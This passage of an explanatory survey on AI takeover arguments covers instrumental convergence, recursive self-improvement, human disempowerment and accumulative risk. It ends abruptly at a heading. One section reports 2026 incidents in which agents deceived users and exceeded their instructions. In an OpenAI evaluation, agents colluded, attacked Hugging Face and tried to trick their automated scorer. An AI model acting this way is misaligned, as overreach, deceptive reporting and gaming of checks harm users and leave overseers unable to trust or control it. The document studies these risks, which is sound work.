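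Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, both distinguish two claims in this thesis, that resources and the rest would help agents achieve their goals and that agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take time and might fail. Some people reply that the drawbacks of getting such things would be small for a superintelligence. But a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about what the agent wants.

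Gallow tests the second claim with decision theory. He imagines Sia, a perfectly rational superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. An observer who knows nothing else about her should expect her to value every outcome equally on average, think her as likely to value an outcome above that average as below it, and treat her attitude to one outcome as no evidence of her attitude to another. In a single choice between two options, she is therefore equally likely to prefer either. For example, if she could either seize a power station or leave it alone, her rationality would give no reason to think she is more likely to seize it.

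Gallow finds that when Sia has three or more options, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. He assumes that the observer's uncertainty about how much Sia values each outcome follows a bell curve. The spread of her possible values for an option is then proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. That square root is 1 for an option with one certain outcome. It is only a half for a gamble on four equally likely outcomes, because averaging four unknown values makes extreme results less likely. An option with a wider spread is more likely to be either the best or the worst available. Given one certain option and two such gambles, Sia would choose the certain one about 40% of the time and each gamble about 30% of the time.

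That tendency is weak and has no clear connection with power. Becoming more intelligent might even leave more to chance, since Sia could not know what she would choose afterwards. Gallow also finds tendencies to preserve present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to favour options that allow more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence, and concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

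The results for single choices do less damage to Bostrom's argument than they seem to, because power is mainly useful for later decisions, and an agent making a single choice has no later decisions to make. The tendency to keep more choices open is closer to what Bostrom had in mind. Gallow denies that this tendency is the same as seeking power, though he allows that the two may overlap in particular cases.

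A bigger difficulty is that real AI systems won't get their desires from a random draw, as Sia does. Gallow assumes a random draw for the sake of argument but says it is fair to doubt that assumption, since a system trained for some task is more likely to want to do that task. Bales and colleagues therefore want both sides to study the goals that future systems are most likely to have. In one of Gallow's examples, a system wants only to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, so hoarding resources would delay it. A system told to maximise a company's market share over twenty years would have many uses for money and political influence, and a reason to avoid being switched off. Whether AI systems seek power may depend mostly on how long-term and open-ended their goals are, which developers can partly control.

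Some critics dispute particular items on Bostrom's list. Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, the same problem that people face with AI. His argument depends on the AI wanting its present goals to survive. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. If that is right, goal preservation does not belong on Bostrom's list, and Salib loses his main reason for expecting an AI to avoid improving itself. Even if AI systems did not want to improve themselves, their developers would still want to improve them.

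AI systems might also want power only mildly. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare them with nation-states, which seek power but do not always destroy their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. An AI that placed a modest value on human lives might similarly stop well short of causing human extinction. It could still take over, as many empires have ruled people they did not want to kill.

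### Getting power, and getting the chance

AI systems might gain power by being far better than people at tasks such as persuasion and weapons research, an advantage Bales and colleagues call "supercapability". They might also gain it through numbers, because software is easy to copy and many cooperating systems could achieve a lot even if no single one were extraordinary. Or people might hand power to AI systems because they are useful, even if they are not superintelligent, as when an army lets AI control its drones or a ministry replaces its caseworkers with AI.

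Bales and colleagues review an argument that powerful AI systems might compete with people for resources, or disempower people to prevent interference, and that the results could be catastrophic. Whether AI systems can gain power only at humanity's expense is a separate question.

People might deploy dangerous systems because they do not believe the warnings, or because a rival company or country will do it if they don't. They might also be deceived by a system that appears safe during development and becomes dangerous after deployment, which is called "deceptive alignment". Steven Pinker and others answer that designers and regulators can prevent this, and that a catastrophe would be bad for business. Uber had that commercial incentive, but its engineers still switched off the emergency brake on a self-driving car that then killed a pedestrian. This incentive also works only against dangers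 that a company can foresee.

### The singularity hypothesis

AI systems might help build supercapable ones. According to the singularity hypothesis, once AI systems can contribute to AI research, their abilities will improve rapidly, with each improvement speeding up the next. If this is true, very capable systems could arrive quickly, leaving little time to find out what their goals are. The power-seeking argument does not depend on this hypothesis, since AI systems could also gain power because there are many of them or because people delegate power to them.

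In 2010, David Chalmers gave the best-known philosophical version of the argument that AI will become far more intelligent than humans. He argues that humans will build AI as intelligent as themselves, since evolution has already produced that level of intelligence and there is no obvious barrier to producing it artificially. If the method can be extended, AI that surpasses most humans will follow, and that AI will help to produce AI far beyond human level. The last step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, so each generation of AI can design a better one.

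Bostrom similarly compares the effort going into improving AI, weighted by the quality of that effort, with how hard AI is to improve, which he calls "recalcitrance". He expects the effort to grow, especially once AI systems supply most of it, while recalcitrance stays level or falls.

David Thorstad objects that Chalmers does not adequately support the proportionality thesis. He finds some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance unconvincing, and thinks the others do not point to an intelligence explosion. He also expects the rapid growth of recent decades to level off. Self-improvement alone would not prevent this, because the gains could shrink with each generation. If one AI designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on, no generation will ever be much more than 21% better than the first AI.

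Bales and colleagues add that "proportionate" makes sense only if one can say how many times more intelligent one system is than another. If systems can only be ranked by intelligence, like runners in a race where nobody recorded the times, the thesis cannot be stated. Bales and colleagues still find the thesis less outlandish than it may seem, because the gains could take years of trial and error or come from AI giving human engineers ideas, and the thesis only needs to hold for long enough to produce AI far beyond human level. They think neither side has made a fully convincing case.

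### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Economists have since replaced proportionality with quantities that are measurable in principle. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and computing power stopped growing. Their basic model has two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms directly make further improvements easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and those systems help find further improvements.

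Each link in the model has an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that a 1% change in another causes. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the loop's strength. If the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, progress keeps accelerating. At exactly 1, it continues at a steady percentage rate, and below 1 it gradually slows.

As an invented example, suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.2, and a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI systems 0.5% more capable. If a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 1%, the total is 0.2 + (0.5 × 1), or 0.7, and progress slows down. If the same gain speeds up research by 2%, the total is 1.2, and progress accelerates. History gives Thorstad some support, because the direct loop has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, but the outcome depends on how much AI adds.

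Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much AI engineers say AI helps them, the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold but seems to be rising. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They discuss several possible bottlenecks, including data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

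Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures show that AI is doing much more of their work. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that its Claude models write 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before it released a preview of its coding agent. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. But code and spending are poor measures of scientific progress. For example, a laboratory could write eight times as much code and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish.

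*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why the speed of progress does not show whether AI self-improvement has begun to amplify itself. In its model, feedback can become strong enough to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, so anyone who waits for a visible acceleration may notice the change late. Progress can also be rapid without this feedback. For example, a company that doubled its computing power every year might advance quickly with hardly any help from AI.

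Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, offer the clearest counterargument to Thorstad. They accept that ideas become harder to find, but argue that automation can make up for this when progress in one research field helps others and higher output pays for more research. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it does not predict when that will happen.

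Acceleration might also be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from broad ones that matter in the wider economy. Chalmers's argument can allow for this, because it applies to any ability that amplifies itself and to others closely correlated with it. The power-seeking argument depends on whether skill at AI research is correlated with skill at persuasion, strategy or war. A system that could halve the cost of training its successor might still be bad at negotiating with a government.

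### What AI agents did in 2026

For years the evidence on power-seeking consisted mainly of theory and small experiments. By 2026 there were also records of agents deliberately exceeding their instructions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The list contains only the cases METR has found, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. In a June progress report, METR (2026) concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

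The largest incident described in these reports came the following month, while OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' written reasoning. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed interest in the automated scorer for their work, mostly because they hoped to trick it. Sixty-six showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 21 mentioned helping the other agents.

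This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents had the modest goal of passing a test, and they pursued access, credentials and allies because these seemed useful for achieving it. The incident also supports the claim that agents can gain power through numbers, since Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time.

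Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts, to gather information for the other agents. An agent that put its own survival and success first would not do that, although some of these agents had already concluded that they had almost no chance of success.

The incident is also relevant to Müller and Cannon's hope that reflection would restrain a capable system. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email a stranger because it considered this social engineering. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent tried to alert a human. Müller and Cannon could fairly reply that these systems lack general intelligence in their sense, but the agents were still able to recognise an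 ethical objection and carry on regardless.

Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and did not check the classification of motives in detail. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive humans, but could not rule out stronger cases.

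One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do so. This explanation is plausible but hardly reassuring, because the theory of instrumental convergence is about exactly such useful side-goals. The agents' aims may have limited the harm more than their scruples did. An agent trying to pass a test has little use for power once the test is over, but one told to increase a company's profits for the next ten years could keep finding uses for it.

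## If AI systems gained great power, would humans lose theirs?

An AI system could become rich and influential without leaving people any less powerful. Most writers on AI takeover try to show that AI systems might gain power, and pay less attention to what would then happen to people. Bales instead assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems will seek and obtain a great deal of power and will not care about human flourishing, and asks whether this would disempower humanity.

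### Two senses of "power"

The shortest argument is that AI systems will gain power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that humans will therefore probably lose power.

Bales objects that the argument uses "power" in two different senses. Domination always has a loser, because it means holding illegitimate power over someone. Power-to, the ability to do things, can grow without anyone losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before, but the patients who recover can also do more. AI systems are usually expected to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. That is a claim about power-to, so it does not follow that anyone else must lose power.

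Mathematical work on power-seeking leaves the same gap. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain sense, agents with more options usually have more power. They measure an agent's power by how well it could do if it acted in the best way, averaged over the goals it might have. Suppose every outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the agent. If someone switches it off, it gets one fixed outcome, worth 1/2 on average. If it stays on and can choose between two outcomes, it can take the better one, worth 2/3 on average. Staying on therefore gives it more power, but the calculation doesn't include other people. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent could want this kind of power in order to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

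Bales sees two ways to repair the argument. One is to show that AI systems would also gain power over people. The other is to show that they would deprive people of power by acquiring or using power-to, even if they never gave anyone an order.

### Power over people

AI systems might seek power over people because people can do useful work and can get in the way. A system with the goal of building a dam, for example, could use engineers, and might also seek to control anyone who could switch it off or build a rival.

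Whether this would be domination depends on what makes power legitimate. Bales takes two tests from Amy Allen. On the stricter test, power over someone is domination unless its holder uses it for that person's benefit. AI systems that did not care about people would fail this test even if they treated people well. The looser test requires only that the person benefits, so a system that paid its engineers well might pass even if it cared only about the dam. Bales prefers the stricter test, though he thinks the benefits could still weigh against the harm of domination. That test may be too strict, since it would count many ordinary employers, who hire people only to make money, as dominating their workers. On the looser test, whether AI systems would dominate people depends on how they would use their power.

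Incapacitation, the loss of people's ability to build good daily lives, would require more than this. Paid work for an AI system might even improve people's lives. To stop people from being a threat, the system might only need to keep a few dangerous technologies away from them, as governments already do.

Bales thinks incapacitation becomes more plausible if AI systems have broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. A trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limits on when or how, has a much broader goal than one that only has to advise on a single trade within the next minute. The system with the broader goal could always use more human labour, and even minor human interference would hinder it somewhat. It might therefore work people to exhaustion and punish small acts of disobedience.

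Disenfranchisement, humanity's loss of influence over civilisation, also depends on how far-reaching an AI system's goals are. A system with a narrow goal usually has no reason to care how society develops, while one with plans for the next thousand years might want to use all of society's resources to carry them out. But Bales allows that if seizing control were easy enough, many systems with narrow goals might agree to seize it together and use it for all their goals.

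### The Goldilocks zone

The argument from power over people applies to AI systems of intermediate strength, in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weak system could not gain control of people. A system has reason to control people only if they are useful or dangerous to it, and a very strong one could do their work better itself and would have little to fear from them.

If AI improves gradually, some systems will probably pass through a stage where they are strong enough to control people but still benefit from human labour. But that stage might not exist, because any system strong enough to control people might also be strong enough not to need them. Bales notes that a system with uneven abilities could seize power and still benefit from human labour. This seems quite plausible, since a system that could break into a bank's computers might still need people to repair its power station.

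Bales also suggests that a system might disempower people only while it was in the zone, and leave them alone once it no longer needed or feared them. Mohseni (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. An AI system that wanted ever more land, energy and materials could outbid people for them even if people were neither useful nor dangerous. Most of the horse and mule population in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced the animals, even though they posed no threat to anyone.

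### Force or trade

The argument from power over people is also simplest if force works better than trade. Countries often buy what they want from each other because war harms even the winner. An AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation, and people would have other AI systems to help them. If several powerful systems were competing, people might ally with some against others.

Trade can also discourage war by giving each side something to lose. Bales cites research suggesting that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make it more likely, because each partner matters less. Competition among AI systems might therefore give people allies while making each system less dependent on peace with people.

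Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models a superintelligence that wants zinc, which people own and produce, and that does not care about their welfare. If people can punish theft severely enough, and they would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the superintelligence trades with them. If it is too strong to punish but people can move their production to a rival's territory, it may take only a little so that they stay.

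With no rivals, it can steal everything now, after which people produce less, or take a moderate share every year. Let *S* be its gain from taking everything in the first year, *s* its yearly gain afterwards, and *T* its yearly gain from taking a moderate share. Let *δ* be the value it places on next year's gains relative to this year's. It chooses the moderate share if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

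For example, if *S* is 100, *s* is 20 and *T* is 60, it takes the moderate share if it values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could last for a very long time, and concludes that it would rule people as a rational autocrat rather than ruin them.

This is fairly reassuring about survival, but people would still be dominated, since they would be working for a ruler they could neither remove nor escape. They might also be incapacitated, because the ruler would only have to leave them enough to keep them producing.

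Thompson also argues that making AI systems short-sighted could backfire. A system that cares only about the near future has less reason to seek power, but if it already has power, it has less reason to leave people anything. Limiting how far ahead a system looks is therefore safer before it becomes powerful than afterwards. People might have some leverage even against a system that had only one chance to steal from them, because they could produce only what they needed to live on until it paid for more in advance.

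This all assumes that the system wants something people will go on producing. Thompson supports this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the system were better than people at producing zinc, it might gain more by leaving that to them and using its computing power to design new machines.

Mohseni replies that for trade alone to make people better off, their work must be worth more than the resources they need. In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people, and *x* the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI does not care about people, it will give up at most 1 − *θ* of the resources for their cooperation, so trade alone can make people better off than before only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*.

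If technology made resources five times as productive in human hands, people would need a fifth of the resources, under the formula Mohseni uses for examples. They would get that share only if the AI could not produce 80% or more of its output alone. If it could produce 90% alone, it would offer them at most a tenth of the resources. People might accept this peacefully because refusing would leave them even worse off.

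People would also have leverage if they could inflict losses on an AI system, but only if those losses stayed large compared with what the system could produce. Mohseni assumes that AI will depend less on people as it improves, and accepts that new tasks for people could keep appearing. But if AI does come to depend less on people, showing that it would trade with them is not enough to show that people would keep their power.

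During the transition, an AI system that is becoming stronger also cannot credibly promise to keep its present terms once people have lost their leverage. People might therefore halt its development even if both sides could have gained from continuing. Mohseni shows that this can give capable systems, including those that care about people, a reason to hide their abilities.

### Taking what people need

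Bales's second repair concerns the side effects of gaining and using power-to. An AI system that invented a better way to mine copper might leave more copper for everyone, but one that bought up farmland would leave less land for humans. Using power can also deprive people of what they have, as when a dam floods the valley where they live.

If AI systems used their resources to gain power over people, domination could follow under the same conditions as before. Incapacitation could happen more directly. Systems with modest goals would probably need modest resources, although a very large number of them might still deprive people of what they need. A system with an unlimited goal might take nearly everything it could get, including what people need to live.

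This argument does not require a Goldilocks zone, because the system needs no human labour and people need not threaten it. Nor does force have to be better for the system than trade, since a rich enough system could buy the land. The argument is therefore the stronger of the two repairs, although it still depends heavily on the system having broad goals.

AI systems' gaining great power could disenfranchise people if it left them too few resources to build a civilisation worth having. Bales also describes a milder possibility in which people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. AI systems might allow this because they cared a little about people, or because people had weapons that made attacking the Earth too risky. Humanity would flourish on Earth but have no say over most of civilisation. Bales leaves open whether this should count as disempowerment.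 People would lose a possible future, but not any influence they have now.

A little care might not protect people's standard of living. Mohseni considers an AI that no longer depends on people and gives their welfare a weight of *α*, and its own goal a weight of 1 − *α*. For people to be at least as well off as before AI,

*α* ≥ *κx* / (*κx* + *b*),

where *κ* is how much the AI can achieve with each unit of resources and *b* is people's welfare before AI. If *x* is 0.2 and *b* is about 0.63, *α* must be at least 0.76 when *κ* is 10 and 0.97 when *κ* is 100. The exact figures depend on the choice of units, but the trend has a simple explanation. The more an AI could do with a field, the more it must care about people to leave it to them. This would not apply to an AI whose goal could be fully satisfied, and the required weight might level off if people's own productivity grew as fast as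 the AI's. People might also survive with much less than they had before.

### Three imagined systems

Suppose one AI system has a minute to advise its user on whether to sell her shares in a shoe company. Controlling people or buying farmland would hardly help, so even an extremely capable system would have little reason to disempower anyone. Millions of copies giving the same advice could cause a market crash, but that would not be a takeover.

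A second system runs a furniture company and has to maximise its profits over ten years. It needs carpenters, customers and electricity, and courts can fine it, so trade will usually work better than force. It might still spy on its staff to prevent strikes, which could amount to domination on a scale already seen in human firms. It would lose its main reason to control the carpenters if robots replaced them. One such company could not plausibly incapacitate humanity, though an economy full of them might be more dangerous.

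A third system wants to maximise its wealth without limit. While it is weak, it trades with people. In the Goldilocks zone, it has reason to dominate them if force is cheaper than wages. Once it no longer needs people, it still wants their land and energy, so it could incapacitate them. It would also want control of civilisation to protect and increase its wealth. If it counts money as wealth, it may have to keep people or other AI systems around to trade with, but if it counts factories and computers, it may not.

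### How much power would it take?

The third system could cause all three kinds of disempowerment, but only if it became strong enough to overcome governments and rival AI systems. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require AI to gain extreme power. He identifies ten claims that matter to the argument, though not all of them have to be true. They include the claims that some AI systems will have broad goals, that people will be unable to make those goals safe, and that people will voluntarily give such systems substantial power. Bales thinks the case is fairly strong if Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent proponent of the takeover argument, are right about how capable and ambitious AI systems will be. But he finds the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative and considers the matter unsettled.

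Dung (2025), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, defends a much bolder conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, most likely through extinction. The argument has five premises:

1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity can build such AI by then, someone will.
3. If someone builds such AI, some of it will be misaligned.
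4. If some of it is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

The fifth premise is almost true by definition, because Dung calls AI "capable" of something only if it would succeed when it tried. Dung supports the second and third premises by arguing that companies and states have strong incentives to build powerful AI, and that cheaper computing will eventually let many others build it too. All of them would have to align their systems on the first attempt, because nobody could correct a system that had already disempowered humanity.

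Readers can assign their own probabilities to the premises. If each of the first four has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, and the fifth is certain, the chance of disempowerment is about 41%. Dung treats such a figure as a minimum because disempowerment could also happen in other ways, such as people deliberately releasing dangerous AI.

Bales's distinctions matter mainly for the fourth premise. Dung does not rely on the quick argument, but gives two reasons why misaligned AI would want to disempower humanity: to prevent interference and to obtain resources. The first reason is weaker for a system that would certainly defeat humanity if it tried, since people could do little to interfere except perhaps build a rival. The second depends on the system having a broad goal, which misalignment alone does not guarantee. Thorstad observes, for example, that a system that valued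 green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned.

Thorstad argues that Dung and others must show that AI systems will seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity, not just that they will seek some power. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what a system would do when acting on its own, since moral concerns rarely stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, although those agents were not trying to take over the world.

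Dung replies that people who would refuse to disempower humanity would refuse because they care about others, which misaligned AI might not. An AI with a confused mixture of motives would be hard to predict, but Dung sees no strong reason to expect it to be friendly, since only a small fraction of possible goals involve human wellbeing. This last point is weak because developers do not pick goals at random. Dung's better argument is that if thousands of groups can build very powerful AI, a single system with an unlimited goal might be enough to disempower humanity.

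But that system would then have thousands of powerful rivals. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic arguments rely heavily on AI being able to take over very easily and in many ways. Without this assumption, a system has to weigh the chance of failure against what it could gain peacefully. For example, a system that could safely earn a fortune might not risk it on a 5% chance of ruling the world.

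Dung's definition of capability rules out failure, so the first premise requires that humanity will be able to build AI that would defeat both people and any AI systems on their side. Dung points out that AI systems can work fast, copy themselves and coordinate closely, but the systems defending people could do the same. Dung thinks it relatively unlikely that aligned AI would protect people, partly because the first developers to build such powerful AI would have to be responsible and find a way to align it.

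## Can smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

The argument that AI could take over depends on some AI system becoming strong enough to defeat governments and rival systems. Kasirzadeh and Bales have each described a route to catastrophe that begins without such a system, in which familiar harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment build up until societies can no longer cope with them.

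Many people treat these harms as separate from existential risk. In a 2023 interview, after leaving Google, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that his fears about existential risk were different from the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and that hers were not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, the problems Gebru studies could eventually cause the catastrophe Hinton fears.

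### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that existential risks from AI result from "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions" that build up and gradually weaken "systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Resilience here means society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total may alter the climate irreversibly.

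She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes the catastrophe abruptly. Toby Ord expressed the idea behind it in 2020, when he wrote that he understood an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". He explicitly excluded combinations of events that are bad only when added together.

The two views are closer than this suggests. Convergence Analysis' post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes passages in which Ord allows for slow catastrophes. For climate change, he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which could come long before the worst effects. He also counts a collapse as existential even if a remote chance of recovery remains. The accumulative path has a point of no return too, at the triggering event or earlier, so Ord could call its outcome an existential catastrophe. The important difference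 is that one extremely powerful system causes the damage on the decisive hypothesis, while many weaker systems cause it together on the accumulative hypothesis.

This difference affects how philosophers estimate the danger. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne model how humanity might survive advanced AI. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the distinction to argue that their model leaves out accumulative mechanisms and would have to be more complicated to include them.

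### How a disruption spreads

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, to explain the accumulative path in four stages. First, a small disturbance, or perturbation, starts the process. During propagation, connections between parts of the system carry its effects elsewhere. In a cascade, the effects grow as they spread, because each failure puts more strain on whatever is still working. Finally, the system may cross a threshold beyond which a small push changes it completely, much as a glass under rising pressure holds until it shatters.

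In one hypothetical case, an AI system used by hospitals underestimates how much of an antibiotic they will need. The manufacturers' AI systems respond to the smaller orders by cutting production. When hospitals run short, they order three times what they need, and countries that make the drug ban exports to protect their own patients. Beyond some point, no hospital can rely on getting the drug at any price, and correcting the original forecast no longer helps.

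Kasirzadeh focuses on the economy, politics and the military, each of which can disrupt the others. Politics also has its own feedback loops. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist it, and the government responds with more surveillance.

In the paperclip example, each gain in computing power would help the superintelligence gain more, and nothing would limit its growth the way a shortage of prey limits predators. On the accumulative path, by contrast, each AI system affects only some parts of society, and society may partly recover between disruptions while becoming more fragile overall.

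The four stages describe how a collapse could happen, but they don't show that one will. People can interrupt the process at any stage. In the antibiotic example, a pharmacist who noticed the odd forecast could have stopped it on the first day.

### The "perfect storm MISTER"

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, none of whose details are forecasts. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", where the letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

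By 2040 in this story, AI assistants and connected devices have become part of almost everything people do. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Mass surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and people censor themselves because somebody might be watching.

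In this scenario, automation has also eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Political constraints and corporate resistance to higher taxes have prevented a universal basic income from making up for lost wages. The world has also split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs, with separate technologies and financial systems.

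Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have deepened social divisions, which makes it harder to restore order. AI faults that had seemed minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

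The story shows clearly how one problem could worsen another, but its trigger is a poor test of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh says that even a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy world. A trigger that societies normally survive, such as a three-day blackout in one country, would illustrate the hypothesis more clearly.

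### Bales's polycrisis model

Bales develops a similar idea with different evidence. In his "polycrisis" model, AI causes several harms whose interactions lead to catastrophe. He assumes that in the coming decades power remains divided among many people and institutions, change is slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools, and no AI agent has limitless goals like those of the paperclip maximiser. He also assumes that AI will become much more capable and more widely used. He doesn't defend these assumptions, and asks only what could go wrong if they hold.

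The model consists of three claims:

- **HARMS:** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
- **INTERACTION:** these harms will together be much worse than the sum of what each would have done alone.
- **CATASTROPHE:** the combined harm will be large enough to cause, or to be, an existential catastrophe.

HARMS is the easiest to accept. The WannaCry cyberattack, for example, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and AI could make such attacks more common. If many services depended on the same AI, one failure could stop them all, so even a reliable AI could cause worse accidents than the people it replaced.

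For INTERACTION, Bales mentions some pairs of harms, such as cyberattacks that leak the knowledge needed to build weapons. His main, more general argument is that some harms could reduce society's capacity to respond to problems of any kind, which would make all the other harms worse. He describes four ways this might happen.

AI could undermine the social contract by increasing unemployment and inequality. Bales draws on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As inequality grows, more people try to join the elite, both to escape relative poverty and to share its power. Those who fail may try to overthrow the elite, with support from others whom inequality has alienated. The conflict leaves the state less able to govern.

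Dealing with AI harms could also exhaust society. At the busiest times of the Covid-19 pandemic, the British health service had little capacity for anything else. A long series of disasters can produce "disaster fatigue", in which people become defeatist and institutions stop working properly.

Elites might fail to act because their money protects them. A minister who uses a private hospital may hardly notice when a cyberattack closes the public one, and has less reason to worry about it. Jared Diamond has argued that this kind of insulation contributed to the collapse of some past societies.

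Finally, disinformation and rapid change could leave people misinformed and unsure whom to believe. They would then find it harder to agree on what the problems were, let alone what to do about them. Bales accepts that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far.

These four mechanisms matter for human agency even if no catastrophe follows. A society's capacity to respond to problems is a large part of its collective agency. If citizens cannot agree whether a blackout was an attack, an accident or a government plot, they have lost some of their ability to act together, and they will still lack it after the power returns.

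### When three harms cost more than their sum

An invented example shows how the interaction could work. Suppose cyberattacks, unemployment and disinformation would each do 100 units of damage to a country that did nothing about them. A healthy country can prevent 80% of the damage from any one of them. Each would therefore do 20 units of damage on its own, and the three amounts add up to 60.

Now suppose all three happen together, and each reduces the country's ability to deal with the other two by 20 percentage points. The country can then prevent only 40% of the damage from each, so each does 60 units of damage. The total is 180, three times what it would be if the harms happened separately.

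In the example, even a country with no capacity to respond would lose only 300 units, because that is all the damage the three harms can do. So losing the capacity to respond can produce a catastrophe only if the original harms would be catastrophic if nobody responded to them, or if they cause new harms, such as a war.

Feedback loops are one way harms might keep growing. Bales gives the example of disinformation that damages the economy and increases unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more receptive to disinformation. If each round of such a loop adds half as much harm as the round before, the total will approach twice the harm of the first round. If each adds nine-tenths as much, the total will approach ten times that harm. If each adds at least as much as the last, the harm will grow until something outside the loop stops it. Bales worries most about loops that weaken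 slowly or not at all, but he doesn't estimate how strong any real loop is.

### Three end points

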